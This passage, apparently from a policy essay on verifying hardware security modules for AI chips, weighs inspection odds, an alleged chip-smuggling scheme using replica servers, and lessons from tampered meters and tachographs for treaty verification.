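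More inspections help only if each one gives inspectors a fresh chance of noticing the tampering. A state would probably alter all 2,000 modules in the same way. Suppose there is a 30% chance that inspectors know how to detect its method and will spot it in any altered module they inspect, and a 70% chance that they cannot detect it at all. Then 300 inspections have a 28.5% chance of finding the tampering (30% × 95%), and more inspections cannot raise that above 30%. Malta's tampered electricity meters posed this problem, and the manufacturer's own specialists at first found nothing wrong with them. Different kinds of inspection, by people who do not share the same blind spots, would then help more than another thousand identical ones.

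Random selection also fails if the owner can choose what inspectors see. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle AI chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, to stand in for equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The men have not been convicted. The alleged method was simple and did not require defeating a chip's security.

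Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors, on arrival, compare the credentials of the company's representatives with those the company submitted beforehand, test whether the equipment works, and examine its labels for tampering. They also suggest telling owners at short notice to return particular chips. An owner who had sold those chips could not return them, although one who had altered them might have time to send back unaltered ones.

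Repeated inspections improve the odds. If each round of 300 inspections has an independent 59% chance of success, four rounds have a 97% chance of at least one success. But with three months between rounds, a two-week training run could begin and end without an inspection. Inspectors would then have to find traces of tampering afterwards, so a record that the owner cannot erase may matter as much as the number of inspections.

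### The designers' replies

Petrie and Aarne think a module needs to make cheating not worthwhile for most owners in most circumstances. They do not claim that it has to withstand every attack. Owners weigh cheating this way from the start, and this is the right standard for companies. It is harder to apply to a state that believes AI will decide the balance of power, because there may be no realistic penalty that outweighs the gain.

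Their example from arms control, the Biological Weapons Convention, does not help their case much. They say it made cheating less attractive without perfect verification, but the Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years.

Petrie and Aarne also argue that tampering with a large fraction of a data centre's chips without being noticed would probably be difficult. That is plausible for physical attacks, which take time on every device. It is less reassuring if tampering with 1% of the chips is enough, or if the attack needs only software. Altered tachograph software sold from Poland, for example, reached thousands of trucks. Petrie and Aarne accept that a state that found a flaw in the module's logic might exploit it across its whole fleet.

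Cankaya answers that a cheat who wants to stay hidden has to avoid being caught every time, so several layers of checks are powerful. If three independent layers each have a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they catch 87.5% of violations. The case in Brazil supports this, since one soldering mistake exposed a fraud that ordinary inspections had missed.

However, the layers have to be independent. Altered software in a tachograph's vehicle unit can suppress all its warnings at once. Cankaya also acknowledges that a state could practise on copies of the system until its attack worked reliably.

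An alarm is useful only if the other side believes it. Faulty hardware and software errors will also cause mismatches, and a cheat can blame them. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch was a technical error or deliberate cheating. British examiners' 400 unproven tachograph cases show how much can depend on such a procedure. If the module disables chips automatically, a false alarm on one chip in a thousand each year would destroy 200 chips a year in a fleet of 200,000, which would cost $6 million at $30,000 per chip.

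Regular updates are a better answer to flaws discovered later. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a module could block its chip unless the owner installed an update, for example every three months, whereas tachograph workshops can take up to two years to install a security update. A deadline also pressures owners who would rather not cooperate, as the forced key change did for South Africa's prepayment meters.

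But anyone who can issue updates becomes a target, and Eskom's vending system kept producing illegal codes after the key change. Petrie and Aarne would require several parties to sign each update. This would improve on a system that a single breach can defeat, because a thief would have to steal keys from more than one party.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in early modules, which they expect to rely heavily on locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras. They hope that companies will first use the modules to protect valuable AI models from theft, and that this will reveal major flaws before any treaty depends on them. The plan makes sense, but an owner who wants to protect his own models has no reason to attack the module that guards them. The voltage fault in South Africa's prepayment meters became known only when children in Soweto found it. To learn how well a module resists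 tampering by its owner, developers would have to give it to people who profit from breaking it, for instance by paying a large reward for every method they find.
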